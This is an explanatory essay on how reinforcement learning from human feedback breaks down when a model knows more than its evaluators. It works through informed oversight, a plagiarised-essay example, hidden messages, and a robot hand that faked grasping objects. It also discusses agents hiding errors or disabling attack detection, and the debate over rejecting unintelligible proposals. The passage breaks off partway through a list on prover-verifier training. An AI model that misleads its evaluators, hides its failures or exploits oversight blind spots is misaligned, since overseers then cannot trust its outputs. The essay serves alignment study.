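# Why training on human feedback fails when a model knows more than its evaluators

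## How models are trained on human judgements, and where knowledge enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Evaluators, also called raters or labellers, record which outputs they prefer, and training shifts the model towards outputs of that kind. Developers use the method for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to September 2026) describes it as one of several stages in training current language models, alongside training on tasks where a program can check the answer.

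Training rewards the model for winning the evaluator's approval, which is a good guide only if the evaluator can tell good work from bad. When there is a knowledge gap, meaning that the model has information or skill relevant to the quality of its output that the evaluator lacks, a wrong answer can win approval. AI safety researchers have written about this weakness since 2016. It is most severe for naive human feedback, meaning RLHF in which evaluators judge by their own knowledge, without help designed to make up for what they do not know.

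### The procedure

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and on examples of instructions with suitable answers. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the evaluator rate how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes that early projects dropped this rating before training and kept only which response the evaluator preferred. The data then record an informed choice and a guess in the same way.

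Nobody can afford to have people judge every output during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the evaluators' choices. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $y_c$ is the response the evaluator chose and $y_r$ the one rejected, then

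$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The formula has no term for correctness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using".

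The last step changes the language model itself. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Left alone, this process drifts into strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

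$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the one have moved from those of the other, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

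Each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score ($Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one). Real algorithms approximate this. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, whether or not its responses there were true.

The amount of human data can be modest. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the instruction stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers often repeat the process several times, collecting new comparisons of the newer model's outputs.

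### True quality, approval and the reward model's score

Discussions of RLHF go wrong easily because the word "reward" can mean any of three quantities. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each its own symbol:

- True quality ($R^*$) is what the developers actually want, for instance that a program works. Establishing it may take several experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale.
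- Approval ($R^{\text{human}}$) is the verdict of an individual evaluator under ordinary working conditions.
- The reward model's score ($R^{\text{train}}$) is the cheap automatic stand-in for approval, and the only one of the three that the training algorithm ever sees.

The reward model's score can differ from evaluators' approval because the model copies their judgements imperfectly. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare words because of a quirk in the scoring. A person who reads such output rejects it at once, and new comparisons can then improve the reward model. Approval can also differ from true quality. New comparisons don't fix this, because the evaluators who would have to catch the mistake are making it themselves, and even a perfect copy of their judgements would include it.

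For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues built a stand-in for human judgement, which accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task. People's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this stand-in, at 0.63 with other people's verdicts, and at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

When approval follows true quality, evaluators' errors are in principle no obstacle to learning the best behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof about evaluators who see everything and choose the better option with the Bradley–Terry probability. These evaluators often make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. With unlimited comparisons, their choices still determine the true value of every outcome up to an added constant, and therefore the best behaviour. The proof requires the errors to centre on the truth.

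### Why an evaluator gets it wrong

An evaluator can misjudge an output for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, and experiments do not always separate these causes. Suppose a model has written a program that calculates drug doses for a hospital.

| What the evaluator lacks | How the misjudgement happens | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The evaluator has never heard that patients with weak kidneys need less of the drug, and passes a program that ignores it | A pharmacist, or long study |
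| Time | The evaluator knows about kidneys but has ten minutes for 400 lines of code | An afternoon |
| A full view of what happened | The evaluator sees the code and a message of success, but not the test run that crashed | The complete log |
| Access to how the output came about | The evaluator sees a correct formula, but not that the model guessed it and may guess wrongly next time | A faithful record of the model's reasoning |

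Lang and colleagues study the case in the third row. In their example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. If the user assumes that no visible errors means success, RLHF favours the assistant that hides its failures. An expert would be misled as easily as a beginner. The last row applies whenever feedback covers only the final answer. Lambert points out that reward models of this kind do not register errors in reasoning.

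Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) draw similar distinctions in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They class haste and an incomplete view as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. They class tasks that people judge badly even with full information and extended time as fundamental, along with the possibility that a model misleads its evaluators. These categories overlap. They note that an evaluator without time to read everything on the screen has, in effect, an incomplete view. Lack of knowledge also overlaps with lack of time, since most people could learn pharmacology if they had some years to do it. A practical test is whether the same person would get the answer right with a longer session and all the records. If so, the failure was not one of knowledge. Wen and colleagues gave the evaluators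 in their human trials between three and ten minutes per item, so those results cannot count as evidence about knowledge alone.

### When ignorance does no harm

An evaluator can know far less than the model and still judge its answer perfectly. Someone who could never have solved a sudoku can check a completed one by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the grid matches the printed clues. This check is quick and catches every error. RLHF depends on a looser version of this. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions behind preference data. The evaluator only has to pick the better of two answers, which doesn't require recognising a correct one. Evaluators also don't need expertise when their own reaction is what the developers care about, such as which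 of two replies sounds friendlier.

The evaluator loses this advantage if the model instead claims that the sudoku has no solution. With no completed grid to check, the evaluator must either search through the possibilities or trust the claim. Much of the advice people want from an expert is hard to check in the same way. Readers cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one by looking at it, and they will not notice a missing warning if they did not know to expect it.

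Some evaluators in that position will guess at random. Others will go by signs that usually accompany good work, such as fluency, length, citations or an assured tone, and this does much more damage to training than guessing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller "may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong".

### Random errors and shared ones

Suppose 101 people judge the same pair of answers independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the worse answer is a convincing error that lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Adding evaluators therefore helps correct random mistakes, but it makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the same error fools most people.

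Reward models average in a similar way, since they fit one set of scores to thousands of judgements. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing some of the training labels with random ones and measuring accuracy on clean data. On one of its two benchmarks, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half random, and 53%, close to a coin toss, with all random. A uniform shift in the ratings, as when all evaluators are a little too generous, did almost no harm because it doesn't change the order of the outputs. Systematic errors are dangerous when they are tied to a feature of the output, such as an assured tone, that the reward model can pick up and the language model can produce more of.

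Random errors usually average out, but there are known exceptions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that mislabelling rates of 5 to 10% hardly mattered in most Atari games but did significant damage in one, Montezuma's Revenge. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding more noisy comparisons appeared to make the trained system worse. The reward learned from noisy labels matched the true reward well on the kind of behaviour in the comparisons, but badly on the behaviour that training then produced.

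A bias that evaluators share can barely show in their votes and still become a strong habit of the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with evaluators under stress. The paper offers a hypothesis, and its figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the algebra applies to any shared bias, including one that comes from ignorance. In the example, two responses would otherwise split the votes evenly, but in a fifth of the comparisons something tilts the evaluator towards one of them by 15 percentage points. That response's overall share of the votes rises from 50% to 53%, which under Bradley–Terry gives it a lead of 0.12 points in the reward model's score. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is about 3.3 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 11 for $\beta = 0.05$.

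One could try to model the evaluators' bias and subtract it, but Casper and colleagues think the ways people misjudge systems more capable than themselves will be very hard to model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even arbitrarily small errors in a model of the evaluator can produce large errors in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, however, the errors in the reward shrank steadily as the model of the human improved. The paper studied learning from demonstrations rather than from comparisons.

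### Approval up, accuracy flat

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the figures a developer might watch. Evaluators approve 90% of correct answers, 10% of plainly wrong ones and 95% of convincing errors. These approval rates stay fixed during training, which changes only the mix of answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Plainly wrong answers | 35% | 5% |
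| Convincing errors | 5% | 35% |
| Approval | 62% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 84% |

The approval rate before training is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 62%, and the same calculation with the new mix gives 88%. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judge to be right, also rises. Evaluators approve 8.25 of every 40 wrong answers (21%) before training and 33.75 (84%) afterwards. Accuracy stays at 60%. A developer who tracks approval sees what looks like a much better model, but a user who relies on approved answers is worse off, because the share of them that are correct has fallen from 87% to 62%. Only a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on these evaluators would reveal this.

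The formula for the optimised model can produce exactly this shift. Let the score of an answer be its approval rate, and suppose the model always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. On the questions it solves, training has nothing to change. On the others, the model starts with seven plain errors for every convincing one, and convincing errors score 0.85 higher. With $\beta$ at about 0.22 the odds reverse, to seven convincing errors for every plain one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule behind this while studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If a share $p$ of the starting model's responses to a prompt has some feature, optimisation changes that share by

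$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with and without the feature, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. The feature spreads whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, whether or not anyone wanted it. If the starting model never shows it, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

Feedback from the same evaluators helps a great deal on other kinds of questions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 50% of its attempts, makes plain errors in 45%, and makes convincing errors in 5%. By the same calculation, training raises correct answers to 87%, but it also raises convincing errors to 11%. Evaluators who can spot ordinary mistakes teach the model to avoid them, and when the model is able to answer correctly, it mostly does so instead. The harm is concentrated in questions that the model cannot answer and the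 evaluators cannot check.

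## The first statements of the problem, 2016 to 2017

By March 2016 Paul Christiano, later a researcher at OpenAI, had described what he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to score an action that an AI system has chosen, but the system knows something relevant to the score that the overseer does not. The problem arises even when the overseer is more intelligent than the system, whereas most worries about supervising AI concern systems more intelligent than their supervisors.

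*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, an early reply by William Saunders, repeats the set-up from Christiano's post. An agent A receives a task and chooses an action, an overseer B gives that action a reward, and training searches for the version of A that earns the most reward. The goal is for A to maximise true quality "to the best of A's ability". Oversight fails when A could have done better by B's standard but the reward gave it an incentive not to. Mediocre work is not a failure of oversight if it is the best A can do.

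### The plagiarised essay

In Christiano's example, as Saunders retells it, A must write an original critical analysis of some topic and may use a library for research. The library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it while working out the reward. A can therefore take its argument from an obscure book and reword it, and B sees only a good essay. A "knows" what it copied in the sense that the computation that produced the essay drew on that book.

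Suppose the best original essay A can write is worth 5 points, and B would score it at 5. If A instead rewords a chapter by a better critic, the result is worth nothing to B, who wanted original work, but B would score it at 8. Training on B's scores therefore teaches A to copy. Even if B is a far better critic than A, B's skill doesn't prevent this, because B doesn't know where the essay came from.

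Greater speed doesn't help B much either, because A needs only one book to copy from, while B would have to check the whole library to rule out copying. If the library holds a million books and B can read a thousand in the time A takes to read one, B still has only a 0.1% chance of opening the book A copied from. An index would help B find copied sentences, but it would help much less if A had reworded a borrowed argument.

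The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, adopted both the problem and Christiano's name for it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made it one of the institute's eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a 2016 talk, uses the example of a system that writes stories for a human judge. The speaker used stories as a convenient stand-in for plans to cure cancer, which people would have to rate in the same way. A system much more intelligent than its judge might manipulate the judge into giving it a high score. The speaker pointed out that a system could plagiarize without being much more intelligent than the judge.

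### Why a more intelligent overseer is not enough

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's agenda, gave the problem a more formal statement in March 2016. Writing as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, she considers a strong agent B that rewards a weak agent A for an action $y$. $U(y)$ is how good the action is by B's standards, which is its true quality, and $B(y)$ is the reward B gives. She refers readers to two posts by Christiano, one on "adequate oversight" and one on informed oversight, and states what B's rewards must be like for the arrangement to work: $B(y)$ has to be an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A. An estimate is efficient relative to A if A cannot predict which way it will be wrong. One way to write this is

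$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every action } y \text{ open to A}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average A would expect, given everything A knows. If the two sides agree for every action, the action with the highest expected reward is also the action with the highest expected quality, and A has nothing to gain from choosing anything worse.

This condition allows B to be wrong often, even badly, as long as A cannot tell in advance which actions B will overrate. The essay breaks the condition because A expects 8 points for work that it knows to be worth nothing. If A had absorbed the argument without any trace of its origin, B's mistake would be just as large, but A could not deliberately exploit it. Training could still lead A to exploit such a mistake through trial and error, without A ever knowing why it was rewarded.

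A strong overseer does not automatically meet the condition, even though it can work out anything that A can. As jessicat puts it, A "may think thoughts B does not" while choosing its action, and there are far too many possible thoughts for B to go through them all.

Her first illustration is a sudoku with only some of the squares filled in. B wants entries that belong to a complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle but gives B only part of its answer. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match A's entries, so B cannot tell whether those entries belong to a complete solution. (The example needs a very large puzzle with many solutions, because a computer can immediately find the single solution to a newspaper sudoku.) A finished grid is easy to check, as the previous section described, but B doesn't get one from A, so it cannot check A's answer this way even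 though it is the better solver.

Another of her examples involves steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary-looking material. B wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures contain them, so it has to give both kinds the same score. A therefore has no reason to hide messages or to avoid hiding them. B's ignorance does more damage in the essay example, because copied work also looks better than original work. An agent learns to exploit its overseer's blind spot only when doing so brings some advantage, such as a more pleasing result or less effort.

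### Counting the work

Christiano also posed the problem as a toy model in terms of query complexity, a standard measure of difficulty in computer science that counts only how many times someone must look something up. Such a model leaves no room for dispute about what counts as plagiarism or who has better taste. jessicat describes two problems of this kind that use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but has no known shortcut for reversing it. SHA-256, which is widely used in computer security, turns any input into 256 ones and zeros. Anybody can compute the output from the input, but the only known way to find an input that produces a given output is to try candidates until one fits.

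In the version closest to plagiarism, B wants a string that did not come from running the function on a short input. A can produce one honestly by tossing a coin 256 times, or cheat by picking a short input and running the function once. B cannot tell the two results apart by looking at them. If the secret input has 40 digits, each a one or a zero, there are $2^{40}$ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion, and B may have to try every one. Each extra digit doubles B's work and barely changes A's. If B became a million times faster, it could search inputs 20 digits longer, but A could undo this by lengthening its input from 40 digits to 60.

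The task is easy if B instead wants a string that did come from a short input, because A can reveal the input and B can confirm it with one calculation. Similar evidence exists for many good outputs, such as a completed sudoku, a proof or a program that passes its tests. But an honest author cannot show in this way that an essay was not copied, because no single document proves that it wasn't taken from any of a million books. jessicat mentions that A could draw its random string by a procedure that B can verify, but she doubts that this would work for problems much different from the toy one. Asking agents to back up their work therefore helps most with claims that something exists, such as a solution, a source or a bug, and least with claims that something is absent, such as plagiarism, a hidden message or a dangerous side effect.

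### Rare checks with heavy penalties

An overseer who cannot check everything could check a little and punish any cheating severely. Saunders worked out this proposal, based on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain. B opens a few books at random and, if one shows that the essay was copied, gives a negative reward whose size is inversely proportional to the chance of detection.

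Checking ten books out of a million gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching a copy. If an undetected copy earns 8 points, a penalty of about 800,000 points brings the expected reward of copying below zero. In theory, this solves the plagiarism problem. Saunders applies the same method to Christiano's toy model, where B draws a random string and tests whether it exposes the cheat.

The method requires an agent that understands the rule and calculates accordingly, which Saunders lists among his assumptions. An agent that learns only from the rewards it has received would copy 100,000 times on average before its first fine, earning 8 points each time. With the one-way function and a 40-digit input, a single random guess exposes the cheat about once in a trillion attempts, so training would end long before the agent was caught.

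Saunders also found a problem for honest agents. An agent that has not read the whole library cannot be sure that its essay doesn't resemble a book in it. Critics have written so much about Shakespeare that an accidental match is likely, so the agent would prefer to analyse an obscure blog post, even if B would value the Shakespeare essay more. He sketched corrections that require knowing the probability of detection, or at least a lower bound for it, and conceded that this is hard to estimate.

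### Seeing how the agent reached its answer

The natural remedy, which jessicat describes, is to let B see A's thoughts as well as its action. B then has all the information that A has, and its reward can again be an efficient estimate. For the essay, a one-line record of which book A opened would be enough.

She adds that B must then understand something about how A is built. That is easy if A looks up books in a separate database, because a log of its requests shows what it read. It is much harder if A learned the book during training. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and none of them is labelled with the title of a book. B could have a complete record of the multiplications that produced the essay and still not know which books A had used. An overseer needs to be able to interpret the reasoning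 as well as see it, and jessicat wanted a solution that depended less on how A is built.

A system could instead explain its own actions. MIRI's speaker asked whether training could produce a report alongside each action to help the overseer judge it, but acknowledged that the report might have the same defects. Christiano had considered rewarding the agent for informative explanations. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this creates a conflict, because a candid explanation can lower the score of the action it explains.

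Training the system to imitate people instead of seeking their approval doesn't solve the problem either. MIRI's speaker discussed a method in which one network draws pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from human drawings. If the judging network is less capable, the drawing network can include very unhuman features that are too subtle for the judge to detect. A lightly altered copy of a real painting would be particularly hard to catch, since most of it is human work.

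### The robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled up training on human comparisons to complex tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a method that would work for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but perhaps not demonstrate it, and that would let non-experts do the teaching. Their agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. Evaluators watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose the better one. Most were contractors who knew the task from a description of one or two sentences.

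On the simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to judge by eye but hard to specify in a formula, and for which no ready-made score existed. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of an evaluator's time.

OpenAI's June 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes an example of this failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw the scene from one side on a flat screen, where a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

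The robot could have learned this behavior without any intent to deceive. The agents started with random movements, and training made the movements that evaluators preferred more common. Closing a hand around an object takes more precise control than hovering in front of it, so an agent was probably more likely to find a false grasp by chance than a real one. If the false grasp won just as many comparisons, training would not have pushed the agent toward a real one.

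The method had several protections against bad feedback, but none covers this case. The researchers fitted the reward model on the assumption that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for lapses of attention but not for an illusion that evaluators share. Evaluators could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data, but someone who thinks they see a successful grasp has no reason to do so. Finally, the researchers kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, which stopped it from exploiting errors in the reward model, but here the reward model had made no error, because the evaluators did approve of the behaviour.

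Human feedback can also fail because evaluators are confused rather than fooled, which may have happened in the Atari game Q*bert. Agents trained on comparisons generated from the game's real score eventually did almost as well as agents trained on the score itself. With human evaluators, the agent never learned to get past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were hard to judge. Developers can see this kind of failure because the agent plays badly, whereas the false grasp looked like success to the evaluators who were supposed to catch failures.

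OpenAI introduced the robot hand with the word "relatedly", straight after a warning that evaluators without a good grasp of a task may give less helpful feedback. But these evaluators understood the task, since any adult knows what picking something up looks like, and they knew more about it than the robot did. They lacked a second angle or a sense of depth, and a few painted lines gave them the missing information without teaching them any robotics. No similar fix exists for an evaluator who can see every word of a medical answer but doesn't know whether it is true.

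### From a robot hand to language models

Christiano's argument and OpenAI's robot support different parts of the case against naive human feedback. The essay and the one-way function prove that a sincere and highly capable overseer can be unable to reward good work over bad. They do not show that a learning system will find the bad work, since in each example the agent starts with the secret and a way to use it. The robot did find a false success, in an ordinary training run that was not designed to produce one. But its evaluators were fooled because they could not see enough of the scene, not because they lacked knowledge, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

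Neither case involved a language model, and the findings don't automatically apply to one. A robot that starts with random movements knows no facts that its evaluators lack, whereas a language model is first trained on far more text than any evaluator has read, including a great deal that is fluent and wrong. Whether convincing errors then become more common depends on how often the model produces them and how highly people score them. The work of 2016 and 2017 measured neither, so it was still a prediction that ordinary training would teach language models to be convincingly wrong.

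## Rejecting whatever the evaluator cannot understand, the debate since 2018

An evaluator who fears convincing errors can give low approval to anything they do not understand. A model then gains nothing from an unintelligible action, meaning an output or plan whose merits the evaluator cannot work out in the time available, so training steers it towards work that people can check. The rule requires no new technology, and a careful manager does much the same with a proposal that makes no sense to them. But it rejects good work along with bad, and it is hard to say which actions it covers.

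### The particle accelerator

Christiano described the drawback of the rule in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with "an inscrutable argument about physics". People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. Anyone who always refuses is "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

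The loss could be large, because a plan can work for reasons that nobody has discovered. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Christiano thought it plausible that much of people's intelligent behaviour also depends on regularities that nobody can explain.

A developer that refuses advice it cannot understand is also at a disadvantage against rivals that accept it. In the interview, Christiano first called competitive pressure, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's possessions were completely secure, a cautious group could move slowly regardless of what others did. In practice, faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of the world's resources. He also expected the first developers of powerful AI to have rivals with systems almost as good, so they would have little room to be selective about how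 they used their own. He later qualified his claim, saying that the problem might still be about a third as large without competition, because most people would still want nicer things next year.

Rejecting whatever the evaluator cannot understand could become expensive, for example in financial trading. Once people understand why a trading signal works, competitors can copy it and the profit disappears. The signals that keep making money may therefore be the ones nobody can explain, and a fund that insisted on explanations would give them up.

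### A hundred proposals

Suppose a model makes 100 proposals. Its evaluators understand 70 of them, each worth 1 point. They don't understand the other 30, of which 27 are worth 5 points each and 3 do harm. Rejecting all 30 prevents the harm but gives up 135 points, so the choice depends on how much harm the 3 would do.

| | Each harm costs 20 | Each harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the unintelligible proposals | 70 | 70 |
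| Accept everything | 70 + 135 − 60 = 145 | 70 + 135 − 300 = −95 |
| Break-even share of harmful proposals | 20% | 4.8% |

The last row comes from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the share of unintelligible proposals that do harm, and $H$ the cost of each harm. Accepting one of these proposals brings an average of $5(1-q) - Hq$ points, which is zero when

$$q = \frac{5}{5+H}$$

That gives 5/25, or 20%, when a harm subtracts 20 points, and 5/105, or 4.8%, when it subtracts 100. The real share in the example is 3 in 30, or 10%, so accepting is better than refusing at the 20-point penalty but worse at the 100-point one. At 100 points per harm, accepting all 30 would gain 45 points if one of them were harmful and lose 60 if two were.

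The evaluators do not know that 10% of the proposals are harmful, and they cannot find this out by reading them. If they could tell the 27 good proposals from the 3 harmful ones by reading, they would understand them, and the proposals would not be in this group.

They could estimate the share of harmful proposals by accepting some and watching what happens, but this is slow and can lead to large losses. To be 95% confident that the share is below 4.8%, they would need 62 harmless trials in a row. At the true share of 10%, the first harmful proposal would come on average at the tenth trial and lose 100 points, after nine good ones had gained 45. They would also miss any harm that is delayed or hidden. Even a good estimate may not hold for the next version of the model, because further training changes the mix of proposals.

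### What counts as understanding

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, defended the remedy in a discussion under Christiano's essay "Thoughts on reward engineering". Dai did not see why the informed oversight problem was a problem, and argued that the overseer can give a low rating to any proposal whose rationale it cannot understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but Dai thought that was acceptable because developers could raise that level later by having copies of the AI assist the overseer.

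Christiano replied that an assisted overseer might never catch up. By the time the overseer could understand a particular plan, the agent would be more capable and finding more sophisticated plans, which the overseer would again have to reject.

Dai then explained that the overseer could "understand" an action without knowing why it works, as long as the overseer could see that it does. By this standard the overseer could accept aspirin, since anyone can observe its effect on a headache. Christiano answered that accepting actions because they worked brings back the original danger, since the agent may know why a result that looks good is actually bad. He gave the example of an AI system that defends a computer network. If its owner rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack, it can earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. Aspirin is different because nobody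 selected it for making patients report less pain than they feel.

Christiano also doubted that the rule had a clear meaning. Dai's proposal relied on evaluators being able to separate actions they understand from those they don't, but any real action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't. A doctor who approves a familiar drug understands its effect on the patient's blood pressure, but perhaps not its effect on a rare enzyme. Evaluators who rejected every action with consequences they did not understand would reject everything, while evaluators who rejected only actions that seemed puzzling would still approve any harmful plan that came with an ordinary explanation.

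In the example of the 100 proposals, suppose two of the 70 that the evaluators thought they understood have hidden harms of 100 points each. If the evaluators reject the other 30, they end up with 68 − 200 = −132 points instead of 70.

Dai next suggested that overseers ask how much they would approve of an action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes approve an action with bad consequences they had not foreseen, but people also do this when making their own decisions. Christiano thought the two situations differed in how the action is found. People who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works, and only rarely stumble on an idea that looks excellent but is harmful. An agent that searches for whatever wins approval can find such ideas regularly. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is harmful and looks better than any honest one. A person who considers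 ten ideas has about a 1% chance of including such an idea, but a search through 10,000 ideas is almost certain to find at least one and will then choose it. Christiano accepted that people who run very powerful searches of their own face the same danger.

Dai had also wondered whether the overseer's disadvantage was a lack of memory. The agent has learned from all its training data, while the overseer starts fresh with each action it judges, so perhaps the overseer should see the data too. Christiano agreed that access to the data was a reason for hope, but nothing guarantees that an overseer will learn as much from it as the agent did.

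The exchange leaves the rule weaker than the accelerator dilemma suggests. The dilemma assumes that people can at least choose safety by giving up some benefits. If they cannot tell which actions they fully understand, they lose those benefits and still accept some of the harm.

### Paying for explanations

Instead of rejecting actions they cannot understand, evaluators could reward the agent for explaining them, by adding a bonus for informative explanations to the action's score. Because of the conflict Saunders saw in this idea, an agent could exploit this scoring by choosing actions that are easy to explain but not especially good, or by choosing actions that look good and leaving out of its explanations whatever would make them look worse.

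In the plagiarised essay example, original work scores 5 points, an undetected copy scores 8 and a detected copy scores 0. Suppose a complete explanation earns another 4 points. An original essay with a complete explanation then earns 5 + 4 = 9, and a copied essay with a full confession earns 0 + 4 = 4. But a copied essay with a helpful account of everything except its source might earn 8 + 3 = 11, because the evaluator cannot tell that anything is missing.

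A much larger bonus makes candour the higher-scoring choice, but it also favours work that is easy to explain over better work. With a bonus of 40, a dull essay worth 2 points that the agent can explain completely earns 42. An excellent essay worth 5 points, of which the agent can explain only four fifths, earns 32 points of the bonus, for a total of 37.

Saunders proposed letting the evaluator learn from each explanation. The evaluator scores each action before reading its explanation, but with every earlier explanation in mind, and gives a bonus only for new information. An agent that has found a convincing error can then submit it with a full confession and receive both a high score for the action and the bonus for the explanation. If it tries the same trick again, both the action and the explanation score badly. Each submission is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by holding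 back a confession.

This only works if a confession teaches the evaluator about a whole class of actions. Learning how to recognise a reworded argument might help the evaluator judge later essays, but learning that one essay came from one obscure book would not help with essays taken from other books. Saunders listed other weaknesses. The agent earns the full reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. Because explaining a deception can be harder than carrying it out, the agent may learn to deceive well before it learns to explain, and in the meantime nobody could detect the problem. The evaluator would never learn of deceptions that cannot be explained in a general way.

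In his other proposal, Saunders tried to define the forbidden actions directly, which would answer the complaint that the refusal rule has no clear boundary. An action would be forbidden if any explanation from some large pool would lower the evaluator's opinion of it. A milder version lets the agent attach its own report and forbids the action only if a further explanation would make the action look worse. Both versions depend on what the evaluator would think after hearing more, so they require an evaluator who is persuaded only by sound explanations. Saunders himself noticed that a pool of every possible text up to some length would include texts that could persuade the evaluator that safe actions were forbidden. Asking a second AI system to supply the objections leads towards debate, which a later section covers.

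### What legible solutions cost

Legibility is how easily an evaluator can check an output. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested what is lost by requiring it. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems, and first rewarded a model only for reaching the correct answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

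The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. The contractors reliably judged solutions written before this training, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions written after it, especially on questions that the model could not reliably solve. The solutions became hard to follow even though the model was not rewarded for confusing people, because nothing in its reward favoured clarity.

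To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. In the main experiment the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Training alternated between them:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
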